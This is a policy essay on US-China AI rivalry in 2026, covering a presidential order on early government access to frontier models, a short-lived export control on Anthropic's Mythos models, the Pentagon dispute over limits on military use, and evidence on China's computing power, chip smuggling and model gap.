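Trump signed the order 12 days after shelving it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. One of the few changes, and a very important one for companies, was to how long the government could have a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order cut this to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14. The other notable change added the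 commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to the officials consulted.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The government asks for early access to models that score above a threshold, which the order calls "covered frontier models". The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out. Bessent and Wiles got their scheme, which Bessent's department will help run, and Sacks helped win a shorter wait. Hegseth got a role for the National Security Agency but no power to stop a release.

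By August, officials were telling OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review did not cover open models, including many of China's. An executive at one company complained that open models could be just as dangerous. The exemption means the scheme applies mostly to the companies least likely to help Beijing, although the government has little chance of seeing a Chinese model before its release anyway.

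### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used a much stronger power. He wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner, anywhere in the world, use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. He said officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

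Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets BIS require a licence from one company without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use for AI models unprecedented. The order also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped build the models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. It presumably had no quick way to separate Americans from everyone else.

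The department later let some trusted partners use the models, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. He said BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic had worked with the department on the review. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

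Lutnick acted as if BIS already had the authority to regulate the use of a model over the internet, but export law did not clearly cover such use, just as it did not clearly cover rented chips.

Hawks could have defended a narrower order. Some already favour keeping model weights from China, and a model that can break into networks could be as useful to the Chinese military as a shipment of chips. But Lutnick also cut off British banks and Japanese engineers, which might encourage American allies to rely on Chinese models. Chris McGuire, who had worked on Biden's chip controls, objected that the administration was loosening controls on China while using export controls "to blast an American company".

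The episode also changed who had influence. Lutnick had lost standing in the White House, but a senior official now told Axios that he was "fixing a problem". Bessent had been the government's contact when Amazon reported concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Both sides agreed that the models were dangerous, so their quarrel was largely over who should deal with the models.

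### Who may limit military use?

Hegseth and Michael share the older hawks' aim of staying ahead of China, yet several prominent hawks took Anthropic's side against them. Saif Khan, who had helped design Biden's chip controls, and the Institute for Progress joined a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Jake Sullivan and 16 other former security officials urged the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that the government could lose access to Mythos because of the ban, and that no company could promise to build safe products if it might be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon disliked.

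Hawks can agree that America needs a lead over China in AI and still disagree about who should control the technology once America has it. Hegseth argues that voters choose the president and the president commands the armed forces, so an unelected company should not be able to refuse a lawful order. Joel Thayer made the practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argued that commanders cannot plan around a vital system if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The China argument strengthens his point, since Chhabra himself assumes that Chinese companies must give their military whatever it wants.

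Private companies built America's lead in AI, and Sullivan's side argues that if the government punishes the best of them, it will lose their products and discourage the others from being candid about their models' weaknesses. Many hawks also object to China because it uses AI to watch its own people. An American company that refuses to help with mass surveillance is defending the difference between the two countries that these hawks say they care about.

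Hegseth's comparison with missiles works better against Anthropic's condition on surveillance than against its condition on autonomous weapons. Raytheon can test the few things a missile does, but soldiers might ask a general-purpose model to do more than anyone can test, so its developer may know best when it is likely to fail. That gives Anthropic grounds to warn about autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon could run its own tests and decide to accept the risk. Amodei's complaint about surveillance is partly about the law, and an AI company has no special authority to say what the law should be.

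The two sides also agree on more than their insults suggest. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do so. The two sides still dispute whether the government may also stop a company's other customers from using its products because the company insisted on conditions. That could affect more than one developer. In an argument over Chinese models, Michael has since called Dean Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot," according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*. Ball was a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan and now works for OpenAI.

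Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance. If it banned the uses that worry Amodei, Anthropic could accept "all lawful uses" without giving up its condition on surveillance, and Hegseth would be accepting limits from legislators instead of a supplier.

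## Does the evidence support the hawks' case?

The evidence supports only part of the hawks' case. By late 2026 China had far less computing power than the United States, in large part because of American controls. But Chinese developers were still releasing models only months behind the best American ones, so the chip shortage had not clearly produced a widening American lead in AI. The hawks also believe that such a lead could settle the rivalry between the two countries, but nobody has been able to test this forecast.

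### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

Dario Amodei's suggestion that a lead might become lasting depends on AI speeding up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but adds that AI may also improve chips and the factories that make them, and that each success attracts more investment.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could widen a short lead. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead when their AI starts making their research four times as fast. Over the next seven months, they make 28 months' worth of progress at the old speed, while Chinese developers only reach the point where the Americans began. The Chinese are still seven months behind in time, but the gap in ability is now four times as large. If Chinese developers lack the chips to speed up in the same way, the gap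 keeps growing.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up its own development. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that leading laboratories have begun using their models to develop the next ones faster.

It is harder to show that better AI would give one country power over the other. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. A nuclear power could then no longer threaten to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Other sceptics expect spies to steal any breakthrough. Even a brilliant design also has to go through procurement and manufacturing.

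America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin, an Asia Society fellow, has worked in the technology industry in both countries. He thinks an American lead in AI could disappear within weeks or months unless Washington was prepared to attack China with untested AI. The nuclear precedent supports his view, since the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But the hawks who expect America's lead to compound think AI will help design its successors, which an atomic bomb could not do.

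### Is China in the same race?

Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China in April that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The Chinese government's "AI+" programme supports his view. Rhodium Group says it calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, a target too vague to measure but clearly about use.

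The hawks can cite statements from China in reply. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of the developer Zhipu AI, told his employees that the company was still pursuing AGI. DeepSeek has the same goal. Chan acknowledges that some Chinese companies talk this way but considers them atypical.

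A company's ambitions don't show what its government wants, but companies are also doing most of the work towards AGI in the United States, so China could be in a race to AGI without an official plan to win it. Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If so, Beijing's interest in cheap, widely used AI is partly a response to export controls, and might change if Chinese developers had more computing power.

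Anthropic's Mythos gave Beijing a stronger reason to care about the most advanced models. Chinese organisations cannot fix the weaknesses that Mythos finds in their software until they have a model that can find them too. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called this "one-way transparency". According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic had not deliberately trained Mythos for hacking, and the skill came with the model's general improvement. The same could happen in biology or chemistry. A government with no interest in AGI would still want the best general models if it couldn't predict which dangerous skill would appear next.

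*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, accepts the hawks' premise that the United States and China are competing to be first, but argues that other countries can manage without their own frontier models. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, writing that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first and that they would like to keep it that way.

### Does the best model matter most?

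*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that in most industries a country gains more by using good AI everywhere than by owning the best. It notes that China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models, and that 72% of people in China said in a survey that they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. These figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of results, because many factory robots use little AI and a hospital can adopt a chatbot without improving its care.

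Graylin makes a similar argument about the armed forces. The Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for sensitive work, and he cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If those reports are right, the American military was getting little benefit from a lead of a few months over China.

Ben Buchanan has the same fear, so he wants build-up as well as denial. But the hawks can reply that wide use needs computing power. An AI agent working for hours on a task needs far more of it than a chatbot answering a question, and Rhodium Group expects the chip shortage to hold back the AI+ programme too. Businesses may also pay more for better models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that the most advanced abilities matter more in business products, where they raise productivity, than in consumer ones.

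Another objection is that rivals soon match any model. Graylin cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, available to everyone, was about as good at hacking as Mythos. But OpenAI is American, so the tests show how short one company's lead over another can be, not how quickly China catches up. Even a short lead can be useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. The hawks also attribute some of China's speed to American chips and copied models, as they did after Kimi K3.

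### Does talk of a race create one?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act first, and because AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Both sides might also neglect safety and lose control of the AI they build.

R. David Edelman, a former cyber diplomat under Obama, asked on the Brookings podcast whether American restrictions had created a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by strengthening the economic nationalists in Beijing. He admitted that nobody may ever know. As early as 2014, before the controls, China had set out to lead the world in chips by 2030. But Chan says that the measures of Trump's first term and the rules of 2022 and 2023 pushed the effort into "high gear". The hawks probably intensified a rivalry that already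 existed.

Graylin blames AI companies and their investors for the claim that any American regulation would let China win. He points out that China regulates its own AI industry heavily and that its developers have kept going. The hawks disagree among themselves about regulation, but talk of a race has helped opponents of regulation, as it did when Trump shelved his order on AI testing. Belief in a race evidently doesn't rule out caution, however. Trump soon signed the order, and Rhodium Group thinks that shared fear of AI hacking was pushing the American and Chinese governments towards talks on safety.

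### How much computing power does China have?

Analysts usually express computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | China's share of the world total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Just over 5% at the end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones |
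| Epoch AI, chip imports | About 10% since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones |
| ChinaTalk | About 14% | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The first figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch based the second on customs and production records, and its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share by that method at 72%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the computing power of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 14% of Epoch's world total of 20 million. The likely range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24%. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as minimums because they can confirm the existence of only some of its systems.

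China is well behind even by ChinaTalk's highest figure, but the controls don't explain the whole difference. American companies have also had much more money. Rhodium Group calculates that they spent five times as much as Chinese companies on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. According to Chan, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years.

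### What can Huawei and SMIC make?

The effect of the controls is easiest to see in Chinese chip production. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from its supplies of memory, the scarcest part of its AI chips. It expected Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the gap in computing power is larger:

Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents

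Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8%

Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Those companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before the December 2024 rule. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

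These figures measure arithmetic, which makes Huawei look especially weak. If Epoch counts how fast the chips read from memory, which matters more for running many models, Huawei's share in 2028 is about 3%. Huawei can also connect thousands of chips into one system, though it hasn't published enough data for outsiders to judge how well those systems work. But its software is poor. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

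SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, still has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Rhodium Group calculates that TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips is more than 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei. Rhodium also estimates that China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than six million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on how many of the processors work and how much capacity goes to AI. Memory would again limit how many Ascends Huawei could finish.

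Chris McGuire, who helped plan Biden's controls, concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. But critics can point to Chinese companies' gains. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of that market before 2023. According to Rhodium Group, the five largest Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have lately grown 36% a year, while sales in China by their five main foreign rivals have fallen 3% a year.

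Both sets of figures can be right, because Chinese companies have won a larger share of a market that the controls kept small. Beijing has also kept out some American chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell.

Nobody can observe a China without controls, but a rough calculation suggests how much they may have mattered. Chinese customers provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022. If they had kept that share and received the same proportion of its computing power in 2026, they would have got:

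0.21 × 23 million = 4.8 million H100-equivalents

That is more than five times what Epoch expects Huawei to make. The figure is probably too high, because some of the 2022 revenue came from gaming chips and American demand has since grown enormously. But without controls Huawei could also have kept using TSMC's factories and Korean memory.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Smuggling makes the controls harder to judge, because a Chinese model trained on smuggled American chips shows little about what China could do without those chips. Jensen Huang once said there was "no evidence" of diversion. But he accepted in closed testimony on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

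The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), uses both supply and market data. For the supply estimate, Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases made up most of the total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed. Epoch then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the market estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell.

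Epoch's middle estimate of chip smuggling was 530,000 from the supply side and 700,000 from the market side. Combining them gave 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It allowed for 10% to 80%, and the same known cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips at 10% as at 80%.

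Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and the Epoch and ChinaTalk estimates are both partly based on that work. Customs records are a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, so the controls make AI more expensive for Chinese companies even when chips get through. But if Epoch's upper estimate is right, most of China's AI computing power was smuggled in, and the controls failed at their main task. The hawks could still be right about what better enforcement would achieve.

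### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, Graylin put the gap at two or three months.

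Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why such figures vary. A day after Moonshot announced the model in July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Whether Kimi K3 appears ahead or behind therefore depends on the test and the model it is compared with. Developers also choose which tests to publish, and a model trained on another's answers may do better on familiar tests than on new work.

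Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead, because companies sometimes hold their best models back, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos. The measured gap also depends on timing, since a Chinese model released just before a big American advance looks close to the frontier at first and far behind a week later.

Even so, the gap between American and Chinese models has not grown as much as the gap in computing power. Better methods probably explain part of this. Moonshot reported that one new technique made training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra computing. Chan thinks copying American models helped but can't account for all the progress, since Chinese researchers have published real advances that American researchers recognise.

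Chinese AI developers still say that a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time. He said Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions and were "far from being able to train" models that large. He thought China was also losing talent because of the shortage, since researchers go where they can run more experiments. An executive seeking investment has a reason to blame a lack of equipment, but Alibaba and Zhipu have made the same complaint.

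### Did the controls change how Chinese developers work?

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around major American policy decisions. They counted how often people copied language-model projects to work on their own versions. Copying of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 copies a week per project, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with a rise of 0.012 for American projects. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on compressing models and running them cheaply.

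This fits the idea that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models that no foreign company can withdraw. But the study shows only that the changes happened together. China's government was encouraging open-source software before 2022, and weeks after the first rule, ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush to build language models. Graylin gives commercial reasons instead, saying that Alibaba released its models freely to sell cloud services and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers.

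If the controls did encourage openness, their effect on the American lead is mixed. American developers can study and use the methods that Chinese companies publish. But free Chinese models take customers from American companies, and people in other countries can build on them without US government approval.

### Who predicted better?

Few people on either side in 2022 made forecasts with a number and a date, and the best account of the Treasury's view is an official's later recollection. Scoring each side's predictions therefore takes some judgement.

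| Prediction | Who made it | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls would limit China's computing power | Hawks | Right, although smuggling and rented chips reduced the effect |
| The effect would grow as AI needed more computing power | Hawks | Right for hardware, but not yet clear in models |
| Allies would follow if Washington acted first | Hawks | Mostly right, but they acted late and with looser rules |
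| China would put more effort into making its own chips | Treasury | Right, though it was already trying |
| China would become almost as capable without American chips | Treasury | Wrong so far about hardware, but the Treasury set no date |
| Controls would badly damage the American chip industry | Nvidia | Wrong so far |

A year after the first rule, CNAS (2023) made two forecasts that have held up well. It expected the gap between the chips China could legally buy and the best ones elsewhere to grow, and opportunities for smuggling to increase as the world's supply of advanced chips grew.

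The hawks have the better record on hardware so far, but the Treasury's main warning was about the longer term. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a Chinese toolmaker that wins its first customers today may not matter until the 2030s. Epoch considered an optimistic case in which China's capacity for making high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026, and perhaps enough to make American chip controls much less useful.

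It is also too early to judge the hawks' claim about models, because Chinese developers trained many of their current models on chips they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. If the rules of November 2026 work and the stockpiled memory runs out, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen over the next few years. If the gap doesn't widen even then, the hawks will find it much harder to argue that computing power matters most.

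### Is the Chinese military the real target?

Dean Ball told The Wire China that the Chinese military can get the chips it needs despite export controls, and that the real contest is commercial. Chinese purchasing records support his first point. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Export controls are unlikely to stop purchases that small, and a few dozen chips are enough for some military research. Tarun Chhabra has conceded much the same about weapons design.

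But some military uses need far more than a few dozen chips. An intelligence agency that wants to search a rival's networks for weaknesses needs a very capable model and enough chips to run it at scale. Such a model can come out of ordinary commercial development, as Mythos did. A limit on China's total computing power could therefore restrain its military in a way that a ban on sales to the military could not. Ball is right that the controls reach far beyond the armed forces, but that doesn't mean their military purpose is a pretence.

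If he is right that the contest is mainly commercial, then the size of the model gap is the wrong test, and the commercial evidence is mixed. Epoch reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But according to Rhodium Group, Chinese models accounted for 41% of 2025 downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, compared with 31% for American models.

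A commercial purpose would also be harder to defend abroad. If Japan joined mainly to keep AI from the Chinese military, as Kazuto Suzuki says, its companies would have much less reason to give up sales for the sake of American companies' market share.
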